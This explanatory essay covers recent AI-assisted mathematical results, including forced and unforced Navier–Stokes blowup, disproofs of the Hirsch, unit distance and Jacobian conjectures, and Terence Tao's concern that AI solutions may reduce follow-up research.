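The proof fills the ring with small ripples that carry momentum. A ripple's velocity averages to zero around the ring, but the momentum it carries can have a nonzero average. Suppose fluid moving outwards at speed 1 also circles the axis faster than its surroundings by 1, while fluid moving inwards at speed 1 circles more slowly by 1. The products 1 × 1 and (−1) × (−1) are both positive, so both streams shift rotation outwards. Two families of ripples together supply the rotational and vertical momentum that the ring needs. An extremely weak outside force starts each ripple, the difference in speed across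 the ring amplifies it, and viscosity then damps it. Further corrections remove the remaining infinite terms, leaving a force that is smooth through the moment of blowup.

Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* calls this method similar to the one Alpöge and Buckmaster used, and the European Mathematical Society traced it to Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng. In both approaches, the coarse flow amplifies much finer motion. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa need their fine layers to have almost no effect on the coarse flow, whereas OpenAI uses its ripples to change it.

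### Was the force a loophole?

Fefferman accepted the result, and Quanta Magazine reports no reservations from him. "I was thrilled that the problem was solved," he said, and he called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. His reaction is good evidence that he regarded C as a real part of the problem. It is weaker evidence of what he expected in 2000, when he switched between forced and unforced fluids without comment in discussing the problem.

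Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports that most experts leave the force out when they write down the problem, because they assume it makes no difference to whether a fluid blows up. Some might therefore say that OpenAI had solved the problem only through a "loophole". The article adds that the method relied so heavily on the force that nobody could be sure of extending the proof to an unforced fluid. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026), which reuses OpenAI's coordinates, likewise notes that the September theorem leaves the unforced statements "untouched".

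The experts' assumption supports both sides. If they left out the force because they thought it was irrelevant, they had no reason to consider a forced solution unfair. But they had no proof that it was irrelevant, and a forced fluid can in principle blow up when an unforced one would not. Whether an unforced fluid can blow up was still an open question on 9 September.

In the same Quanta interview, Fefferman said the singularities mathematicians had previously found in fluids inside a container were less satisfying, because the container might have caused the breakdown. Without a boundary, he said, "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff". One could similarly object that when a forced fluid breaks down, the force is the cause.

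The strength of that objection depends on how much the force contributes. OpenAI argued that the breakdown comes from "the motion of the fluid itself", and the proof supports this. Near the singularity, the terms for acceleration, pressure and friction all become infinite and almost cancel, while the force stays bounded. Lei and Ren (2026), in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, showed that the force can be as weak as one likes if the fluid is already moving at the start. They take a moment shortly before the blowup as the new starting time, then enlarge the solution. Under the scaling rules of the equations, stretching all lengths by a factor of 100 and all times by a factor of 10,000 makes the force a million times weaker, and the vortex still reaches infinite speed.

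Lei and Ren's argument makes it hard to claim that the force overpowers the fluid, but even a weak force could still steer it. If a vortex is unstable, like a pencil balanced on its point, a tiny push at the right moment can keep it on course to blow up, and without that push it may not blow up.

*Mathematicians prove forced Navier-Stokes solutions are not unique in the Leray-Hopf class* reports on a similar earlier case, in which Dallas Albritton, Elia Brué and Maria Colombo showed that a fluid subject to a force can evolve in two different ways from the same starting velocity. Their result applies to a broader kind of solution that Jean Leray introduced in 1934. Vladimír Šverák, of the University of Minnesota, explained in the article that Leray had worked with the unforced equation, but that his solutions also exist when a force is present. The word "forced" in the headline made clear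 that the theorem did not cover unforced fluids.

OpenAI was less explicit. Neither the title nor the abstract of its Navier–Stokes paper mentions a force. An expert can infer one from the phrase "starts from rest", since a fluid at rest stays at rest unless something pushes it. The main theorem and the public announcement both mention the force plainly. The titles of later papers on the same construction include the words "with Smooth Forcing". OpenAI might have avoided some of the argument about whether it had solved the right problem by using those words from the start.

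Other specialists were mostly surprised. Córdoba told Scientific American that he and his colleague were "a little bit in shock", and Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago said the whole community was discussing the implications. Tao, discussing the forced Euler work on 7 September, had already written that Navier–Stokes fluids were widely expected to blow up both with and without a force. He thought proofs of both looked feasible in the near future.

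On balance, "loophole" is too harsh a word for the September result. Fefferman offered statement C on purpose, and proving it took new and difficult mathematics, whereas the misread version of problem 728 took a single line to solve. But C was also the easier statement to prove. OpenAI's proof solved the prize problem as Fefferman stated it, though it gave only indirect evidence about unforced fluids and left open the question most specialists had in mind.

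### November: removing the force

On 20 November Tao announced the two unforced proofs in the last rows of the table above. Both came with Lean versions and relied heavily on AI. The Euler proof, with Matei Coiculescu as third author, was written for people to read. Tao described the Navier–Stokes paper as technically readable, with a clear general strategy, but said it still needed work to become a properly written proof.

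The method is very different from adding layers. It starts from a symmetry of the Navier–Stokes equations. Measure time so that the singularity occurs at t = 0. If u(x, t) is an unforced solution, then so is

λ u(λx, λ²t)

for any positive number λ. A flow is self-similar if this change leaves it exactly the same for every λ, so that it always has the same shape while it shrinks and speeds up. In the 1990s Jindřich Nečas, Michael Růžička and Šverák, and then Tai-Peng Tsai, proved that no Navier–Stokes fluid with reasonable energy can blow up in this simple way.

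Alpöge and Buckmaster used a looser pattern, a discretely self-similar flow, which the change has to leave the same only for one particular λ and its powers. The flow can change shape as long as it returns to its original shape at a smaller size. If λ = 2, for example, each cycle has half the size and twice the speed of the previous one, and lasts a quarter as long. If the first cycle takes 3 seconds, the next ones take 3/4, 3/16, … of a second, and infinitely many fit into 4 seconds. The energy in the shrinking region halves each time, because the squared speed is four times as large and the volume is an eighth.

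A researcher therefore has to find only one cycle, and a computer can approximate one. The approximate flow satisfies N(u) = e, where e is a small error. The error acts as a force in the equation, but it becomes λ³ times as strong in each new cycle, or eight times if λ = 2, so the force would become infinite at the singularity. The approximation alone therefore does not prove even statement C, which allows a force. Alpöge and Buckmaster had to change the flow until the error was exactly zero.

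The square root of 2 gives a small example of how a proof can do this. Suppose that a computer suggests 1.4 as a solution of x² − 2 = 0. At 1.4, the left side is −0.04. Above 1.4, the left side rises at a rate of at least 2.8, so it must reach 0 before x passes

1.4 + 0.04/2.8 ≈ 1.4143.

This proves that an exact solution exists and shows how close it is, although nobody has written it down. For a fluid, the unknown is an entire flow rather than one number, and the researcher has to bound how the equations respond to every possible small change in that flow. If some small changes would grow and ruin the pattern, the starting velocity has to compensate for them precisely.

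The computer's rounding must also not hide a mistake. Interval arithmetic prevents this by storing a lower and an upper bound for each number. A computer might store 1/3 as the range from 0.33 to 0.34, and three times that as the range from 0.99 to 1.02, which contains the exact answer, 1. In the abstract of his July talk, quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), Buckmaster described how researchers use this technique to turn numerical solutions of fluid equations into proofs of blowup.

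Tao called the strategy of the November Navier–Stokes proof "one of the expected paths" to the result, and people had been following it for years. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found strong numerical evidence of a singularity in an Euler fluid inside a cylinder, and Jiajie Chen and Hou later gave a computer-assisted proof of blowup near a boundary. In September 2026 Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar used a neural network to find an approximate self-similar flow for an Euler fluid with no walls (*Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on ℝ³*). They did not complete the proof, but they reduced the rest of it to a long, finite list of estimates.

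### Which statements the unforced proof settles

An unforced blowup in all of space refutes A and proves C, while one in a repeating pattern refutes B and proves D. Tao's announcement says "in three dimensions" but does not specify the space or the starting velocity. The method fits all of space more naturally, because shrinking a repeating pattern also shrinks its cubes. However, a flow that is discretely self-similar at every distance usually has infinite total energy, so a proof of C must also replace the distant part with one that fades fast enough. A blowup in all of space would leave B to be settled separately, although OpenAI had already proved D.

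This distinction matters little to the debate about the force. Critics objected to the September proof because an outside force acted on the fluid, not because of the space the proof used, and the November proof has no such force.

### A step, a detour or a separate theorem

The forced proof does not seem to have been a step towards the unforced one, at least in its method. The September proof puts a harmless remainder into the force, whereas the November proof makes the remainder vanish, starting from a kind of numerical solution that researchers were seeking long before the September proof. The two singularities also differ. In a discretely self-similar flow, the maximum speed grows in proportion to 1/√τ, apart from a fluctuation that repeats in each cycle. The maximum speed in OpenAI's vortex grows slightly faster, which makes its singularity Type II.

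OpenAI worked in the opposite order. Its agents first proved that an *unforced* fluid without viscosity can blow up, and the company used that proof to guide the agents that found the forced Navier–Stokes result.

The forced result might have helped indirectly by convincing people that a singularity existed. Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that ten years earlier nobody had believed in one for Navier–Stokes, but opinion had largely changed before OpenAI's announcement, as Tao's remark of 7 September shows. Alpöge and Buckmaster were also already deeply involved in the subject.

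Specialists can learn from OpenAI's forced proof how ripples can hold a collapsing vortex together, though someone who cares only about unforced fluids could reasonably call the proof a detour. Lei and Ren simplified it by replacing an endless series of corrections with a finite construction. They finished on 27 November, a week after the unforced proof appeared, so they probably did not consider the forced result obsolete.

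The September result is best described as a separate theorem that overlaps with the November one. If the November fluid fills all of space, its blowup also proves C, which would then have two very different proofs. But the unforced theorem does not cover a fluid that starts at rest, because without a force such a fluid never moves. That difference is probably small, since an outside push could first set the fluid moving in the required way. The faster growth in speed is a more substantial difference, and it does not follow from the unforced proof.

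The critics in September were right that the unforced question needed its own proof, which took a different method. Navier–Stokes fluids can also blow up without an external force, so the critics would have been wrong to conclude that one was required. The forced theorem happened to suggest the right answer for unforced fluids but did not imply it. Learning in November that the answer was yes therefore did not change the forced theorem's value as an answer to the specialists' question.

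### Where the prize stands

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not awarded the prize or said which proof it will consider. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) of 11 September said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that the institute's rules would govern evaluation and credit. In an update on 4 December, the institute referred to "claims that the Navier-Stokes problem has been settled" and called the unhurried evaluation valuable. The institute names Alpöge in connection with the Riemann hypothesis, but it names nobody for Navier–Stokes and does not mention the difference between forced and unforced fluids.

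The required two-year wait after publication makes an award before the end of 2028 very unlikely, and it could take much longer. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002, and the institute awarded the prize in 2010, as Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* recounts.

OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize. theHigherGeometer (2026) imagined the institute using its rule on earlier published insights to honour Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. That would make sense if the institute rewards the forced proof, but their claim is weaker if it rewards the unforced one, which relies on numerical methods that other people developed. The choice between forced and unforced fluids may no longer affect whether mathematicians consider the problem solved, but it could still decide who gets the credit.

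## What solved problems have been used to ask next

OpenAI's September proof about forced fluids raised an obvious next question for specialists, which Alpöge and Buckmaster answered in November. Other solutions have led to new questions, new papers and reworded conjectures. In an especially long series, mathematicians twice disproved and replaced the Hirsch conjecture before an AI system disproved the third version.

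### The Hirsch conjecture

Linear programming means finding the largest or smallest value of some quantity, such as a cost, within limits set by linear inequalities. The allowed choices fill a region with flat sides, called facets, in as many dimensions as there are variables. The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in the 1940s, moves from corner to corner along the edges of this region until it reaches the best corner. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that if the region has n facets in d dimensions, any corner can be reached from any other in at most n − d steps along the edges. A cube has six facets in three dimensions, and its opposite corners are exactly three steps apart. A dodecahedron has twelve facets, so the limit is nine, but five steps are always enough.

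Dantzig's wording of the question in his 1963 textbook, reproduced in Ziegler (2012), refers only to "a convex region" and doesn't say whether the region may extend to infinity. In 1967 Victor Klee and David Walkup found a counterexample that does. They took a four-dimensional region with nine facets and two corners five steps apart, then pushed one facet off to infinity. This lowered Hirsch's limit from five to four, but the corners were still five steps apart.

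Unbounded regions are common in linear programming, so this was a fair answer to Dantzig's question. Mathematicians added the word "bounded" to the conjecture and kept working on it. Klee and Walkup had also narrowed the remaining problem by proving that the bounded conjecture would follow from the case with exactly twice as many facets as dimensions.

In May 2010, Francisco Santos announced a counterexample to the bounded version, with 86 facets in 43 dimensions. *A counterexample to the Hirsch conjecture* (2010) starts from a five-dimensional region with 48 facets and two special corners, six steps apart. Every facet touches exactly one of these corners. Each round of Santos's construction adds one dimension, one facet and at least one step to the distance between the corners. The conjectured limit on that distance is n − d, where n is the number of facets and d the number of dimensions.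 It stays at 43 because n and d grow together. After 38 rounds, the distance is at least 6 + 38 = 44, which exceeds the limit.

This raised the question of how small a counterexample could be. Santos's web page about the result, *The Hirsch conjecture*, lists papers that partly answer questions he had left open. In one, Santos, Tamon Stephen and Hugh Thomas showed that no four-dimensional region could be the starting point. Benjamin Matschke, Santos and Christophe Weibel later found a five-dimensional starting region with only 25 facets, which leads to a counterexample in 20 dimensions with two corners at least 21 steps apart.

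An excess of one step in 20 doesn't threaten the simplex method, even though multiplying such regions together gives infinitely many examples with the same excess. Users of the method would worry only if the number of steps grew faster than every polynomial in n and d (n² or n³d, for example). A reader of Geomblog (2010) named this as the next target the same month and thought it "probably doable". That autumn the combinatorialist Gil Kalai ran an open online collaboration, polymath3, to prove or disprove that a polynomial limit exists. This claim, known as the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, then stayed open for sixteen years.

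On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Sophie Huiberts, who studies the simplex method, explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the result is much stronger than a disproof required. Even if a walker can jump in one step between any two corners on the same low-dimensional face, instead of following a single edge, some walks in OpenAI's regions still need more steps than any polynomial allows. So no version of the simplex method that visits only exact corners can be fast on every problem.

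The disproof ends the chain of conjectures about a polynomial limit, but it leaves open how long the walks can get. Kalai and Daniel Kleitman proved in 1992 that about n^(2 + log₂ d) steps are always enough. That bound also grows faster than any polynomial, so the true growth rate lies between the two results.

Huiberts is more interested in what the simplex method does in practice. The smallest region in OpenAI's construction has about 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions, and real software doesn't visit exact corners because it shifts the constraints slightly, which is called perturbation. She and her colleagues had already shown that versions of the method with such shifts run in polynomial time. Together with the disproof, their theorem proves that perturbation speeds up the method, which nobody could have proved while a polynomial limit was still possible.

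Before the disproof, Black and Steiner (2026) had proved that every bounded region is the shadow of a fairly small region in more dimensions, in which a walk of only linear length joins any two corners. Their theorem covers OpenAI's regions, so the long walks depend on how the linear program is written, and adding variables can remove them.

Experts are also still learning the new proofs. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) reports that Jesús De Loera is planning an online seminar on them. Its subjects include an algorithm for solving linear programs, released on the same day. The number of arithmetic steps the algorithm takes doesn't depend on how many digits the data have. OpenAI had also solved the problem behind Kalai's other polymath project, but he was "especially happy" about the Hirsch result.

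Each rewording kept Hirsch's purpose, to learn how many steps the simplex method might have to take. The changes resemble those Lakatos described for Euler's formula, except that here the repaired statements were also false. The second and third disproofs needed far more mathematics than the first.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n pairs, and a finer grid does better. On the grid of whole-number points, each point away from the edge has 16 others at distance √65, because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and the two numbers may come in either order with either sign. Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes 1 gives about 8n pairs. By choosing better distances for larger grids, Erdős reached

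n^(1 + C/log log n)

for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent tends to 0, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its models had found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for a fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n. The conjecture as written was also the one people cared about, so nobody had to correct it before judging the answer.

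The proof replaces the whole-number grid with many-dimensional grids from richer number systems and projects them onto the plane. Roughly, each added dimension multiplies the number of points by one fixed factor and the number of unit steps from each point by another. If those factors were 1,000 and 2, for example, each of the n points would be one unit away from about n^0.1 others, because 1,000^0.1 is about 2. The hard part is showing that suitable number systems exist in arbitrarily many dimensions. The model did this with tools that number theorists knew well but had not expected to matter for points in a plane.

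Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper that explains it. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then raised the gain δ in the exponent from about 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸ in the AI proof (Devlin, *AI solves an 80 year-old Erdős problem*) to 0.014. With Sawin's value, the factor n^δ reaches 2 when n is about 3 × 10²¹. With the original value, n would need to have roughly 5 × 10³⁶ digits.

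The next question is how fast the number of pairs grows. When OpenAI made its announcement, mathematicians knew that the exponent was at least 1.014 for infinitely many n and at most 4/3, an upper bound from 1984. For eighty years, most mathematicians had expected the exponent to be 1, and the disproof did not indicate what value to expect instead.

Bloom asked in the companion paper whether people now understood discrete geometry better and answered "a moderated yes". He wrote that number-theoretic constructions could do more for such questions than anyone had suspected, and that he expected number theorists to look at other problems in the field within months. Litt called the result the first from an autonomous AI that he found "exciting in itself", according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026).

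Bloom and Sawin soon took up another of Erdős's favourite subjects. With Schildkraut and Zhelezov, they wrote a paper disproving a form of the sum-product conjecture, which says that any n numbers have close to n² different sums or close to n² different products. A footnote in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists their paper as subsequent research. That is a good sign for Bloom's forecast, although he co-wrote the paper himself.

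### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map uses polynomial formulas to turn n numbers into n new ones. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volume near each point. Wherever the determinant is not zero, nearby inputs have different outputs, so the map can be undone locally. The Jacobian conjecture, which goes back to Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939, says that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the whole map. In one dimension this is easy, since a polynomial with a constant nonzero slope is a straight line. A function that is not a polynomial can have a nonzero slope everywhere and still have no inverse. Over the complex numbers, for example, the exponential function never has slope zero but sends both 0 and 2πi to 1.

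In July 2026 Alpöge posted a counterexample in three dimensions on social media. He credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work that led to the map, according to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. The three outputs are

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

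f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but three different inputs give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). Leaving the extra variables unchanged extends the counterexample to more than three dimensions. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* recalls that in 2017 a user of a mathematics forum wrote that "some smart undergraduate" might simply write down such a formula.

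Anyone can check the example with a page or two of algebra, but the formulas don't show how they were found. Three polynomials of degree 7 have only 360 coefficients to adjust, while the determinant built from them could have more than 1,300, all but one of which must be zero. Tao therefore thought it highly unlikely that anyone would find such a map by brute force.

Explanations of the counterexample appeared almost at once. *Graded Keller maps and the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) cites one that the mathematician David Speyer posted on 20 July. Tao published his own, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the next day.

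Tao starts by multiplying a linear expression L = as + bt by a quadratic one, Q = cs² + dst + et², to get a cubic in s and t. A typical cubic has three different linear factors, and any of them can serve as L, so three essentially different pairs (L, Q) have the same product. But as long as L and Q share no factor, one can undo the multiplication locally, because a small change in the cubic moves its factors only slightly and one can still tell which was L.

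The pairs (L, Q) have five coefficients. Tao imposes two conditions on them, one that stops L and Q from sharing a factor and one that fixes the coefficient of s²t in the product at 1. This leaves a curved three-dimensional set. It turns out that a polynomial change of coordinates flattens the set into ordinary three-dimensional space, and multiplication then becomes Alpöge's map, apart from trivial changes. The three inputs with the same output correspond to the three ways of taking a linear factor out of

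s²t − t³/4 = t(s − t/2)(s + t/2).

| Input (x, y, z) | Linear factor, up to sign |
|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | t |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | s − t/2 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | s + t/2 |

This account explains why the map is three-to-one, but not why the curved set flattens out. The flattening happens for only one of the three kinds of condition Tao could have placed on the cubic. He verified it by calculation and said he had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

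Others looked for different ways to derive the same map. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) begins with the guess that the third output might be x + x²y + x³z and arrives at essentially Alpöge's example. Rescaling the variables in f₃ gives exactly the guessed expression. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen used simple properties to explain which products of x, y and z occur in the formulas, but left the coefficients as an open problem.

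The two-dimensional case of the Jacobian conjecture has replaced the general conjecture as the open question. *Around the base ideal and the base locus of a Keller map* (2026) described it as still open in November. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026) notes that T. T. Moh had verified it for polynomials of degree up to 100. Removing one of three factors can't produce a counterexample in two dimensions, because Stepan Orevkov proved in the 1980s that no map of the plane that meets the conjecture's conditions is three-to-one. A counterexample there would have to send more than three inputs to the same output.

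People have also asked which restricted versions of the conjecture still hold in higher dimensions. Mathematicians had long known how to reduce the general conjecture to maps of a special form, which add a correction to each variable so that the matrix of the corrections' derivatives is nilpotent (some power of it is zero). Because this reduction can add dimensions, Alpöge's example gives a counterexample of the special form in some higher dimension but does not settle the three-dimensional case, as *Nilpotent Jacobian maps in dimension three and stable tameness in block extensions* (2026) points out. That paper develops a classification of the three-dimensional maps of this form. In *On endomorphisms of affine spaces and the Jacobian problem*, Vasiu (2026) proved the conjecture for certain maps that pass through one extra dimension and then drop it, and disproved several related conjectures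 in other number systems.

Some of this work may have been under way before July. Specialists had studied Keller maps (maps with a constant nonzero determinant) for decades, and a researcher with a half-finished paper had good reason to add a paragraph about the counterexample. The solution more clearly prompted the explanations by Speyer and Tao and the new routes to the map.

### Two smaller Erdős problems

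The AI proof for problem 1051, which concerns the sum 1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + …, led to a research paper that people and AI wrote together. Erdős had asked about sequences in which the number of digits roughly doubles from one term to the next, though the growth may be uneven. A short calculation shows there was room for a more general theorem.

Suppose the sum is a fraction with denominator q. Multiply everything by q · a₁a₂…aₙ. The total and the terms up to 1/(aₙ₋₁aₙ) become whole numbers, so the remaining terms now add up to a positive whole number, which is at least 1. Before multiplying, those terms added up to about 1/(aₙaₙ₊₁), because the later ones are tiny by comparison. So q · a₁a₂…aₙ₋₁ must be at least about as big as aₙ₊₁. But if the number of digits doubles every time, the product a₁a₂…aₙ₋₁ has only about half as many digits as aₙ₊₁, which is a contradiction for large n.

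If each term has r times as many digits as the previous one, the product has about 1/(r(r − 1)) times as many digits as aₙ₊₁. The contradiction therefore appears whenever r exceeds the golden ratio, 1.618…, so the number of digits doesn't have to double at each step if the sequence grows steadily. Uneven growth takes more care and is a proper research question.

For Problem 728, Pomerance's follow-up and Tao's remark about larger gaps showed number theorists that they had underused a method they already had. The repaired statement also gave them the sharper question of how large the gap can be. For both problems, an expert or a team quickly saw what else the argument could prove.

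### Tao's warning of 3 September

On 3 September 2026, five days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Tao used the problem in a six-part thread to explain how an AI solution could harm a field. He began by saying that a theorem about blowup would not radically change the work of engineers and weather forecasters, who already know from experience what their simulations of fluids can and cannot do. The benefit to mathematics, he said, has to come from the ideas people develop while working towards an answer.

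Tao wrote that until recently the problem had looked like a future success for AI-assisted research, with the tools helping both to solve it and to prepare the next round of progress. He now saw a realistic chance of a mostly AI-generated solution that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". In his scenario, according to eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), a company with enormous computing power runs an automated search and keeps the process private, so the problem is technically solved but mathematics gains almost nothing.

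In a talk, *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, Tao explained that when people solve a problem, they record where they got stuck, cite earlier work and learn from what failed. They and their readers also become better mathematicians. An AI system can solve the problem without any of this happening, and once the answer is public, fewer people have a reason to work through it themselves.

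Tao was largely right about OpenAI. The company ran a huge internal search. Its agents used 300 billion tokens on all the problems they attempted, which Willison calculated would have cost $15 million at the public prices for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI published the finished proof but little about how it was found. Its October release was no more open about this. Leech and colleagues report that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a compressed summary of the model's attempts.

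Competition also interrupted attempts to understand the results. Buckmaster told Scientific American that the AI-written explanation of his and Alpöge's proof was barely readable. The two were working through it step by step, so that other researchers could follow it, when they heard that OpenAI was pursuing the same problem. They published sooner than Buckmaster had wanted.

The prediction that mathematics would gain almost nothing has fared worse. Lei and Ren simplified OpenAI's proof of forced blowup within three months, and Alpöge and Buckmaster then removed the force. But the September result does not fully test the prediction, because it left open the question most specialists had in mind. If OpenAI had proved an unforced blowup in September, mathematicians would have had less left to work on. They have been in that position only since 20 November, too recently to know whether interest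 in the problem will fade.

The refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis is a useful comparison, because it left no loophole. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of simple conditions. It says that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c > 0. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm whose exponent is only about

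n · log log n / √(log n),

which eventually drops below any fixed multiple of n. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and Bernardo Subercaseaux noticed a consequence for a standard model of computation. Researchers had used the hypothesis to show that many other problems are hard, so they now also have to ask which of those conclusions they can rescue.

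OpenAI seems to have accepted part of Tao's criticism by then. In October the company announced this result and two others in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, where it described its manuscripts as "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who introduced the hypothesis in 1999, agreed to examine the algorithm with Ryan Williams.

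Matrix multiplication shows a different danger from the one Tao described, which is that AI can answer an excellent new question before most people have digested the result that raised it. Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes about n^ω steps, and theorists have spent decades trying to lower ω. In October OpenAI reduced it to 2.25. Bill Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), recalls expecting that either somebody would improve on 2.25, or a few weeks would pass without progress and he would begin to suspect that it was the best possible. It had never occurred to him that anyone would prove it was, but OpenAI did so in November for a class of arithmetic circuits.

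Some specialists have responded by postponing the next question. Hung Le had worked for more than a decade on whether the distances in a planar network (one that can be drawn flat without crossings) fit, up to a constant factor, into a space where distances are sums of differences between coordinates. OpenAI's October release included a proof that they do. In *OpenAI Math Dump Hits My Home*, Le (2026) named the natural next question, which is whether the same is true of a much wider family of networks. He predicted that a solution would follow, but wrote that understanding the new proofs was now more important than "churning out another result". He had always thought the original problem was hard because people didn't understand planar distances well enough, and he hoped the proofs would show what they had been missing.

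### Measuring the effect of a solution

Follow-up takes time, and these solutions are very recent. Forty-three years passed between the first and second disproofs of the Hirsch conjecture, and another sixteen before the third. At the start of December 2026, the unit distance proof was less than seven months old and the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture was less than two weeks old. Early activity can also be a poor guide to what follows. In the first few months after Hilbert's 13th problem was answered in 1957, nobody could have known that work on it would mostly stop.

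Famous problems attract attention no matter who solves them. Hundreds of mathematicians had thought about the Jacobian conjecture, and many would have studied a counterexample from a graduate student just as eagerly. The number of papers that follow a solution therefore depends partly on how famous the problem already was, and partly on how easy papers have become to write now that researchers can use AI for the follow-up too. Tao, for example, discussed the Jacobian counterexample with a chatbot, which he also used to confirm several of his calculations.

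Papers are also much easier to count than the work people decide not to do. A student who abandons a thesis topic after an AI solves the problem, or a specialist who moves to another field, may leave no trace. If Tao is right about the harm, much of it will be abandoned work of this kind.

To roughly estimate what would have happened without AI, researchers could match the problems that OpenAI's model solved for the October release with unsolved ones of similar age, subject and previous attention, and follow both sets for several years. The match would be imperfect because the solved problems were probably easier, but the comparison would still help separate the effect of a solution from the attention a problem was already receiving.
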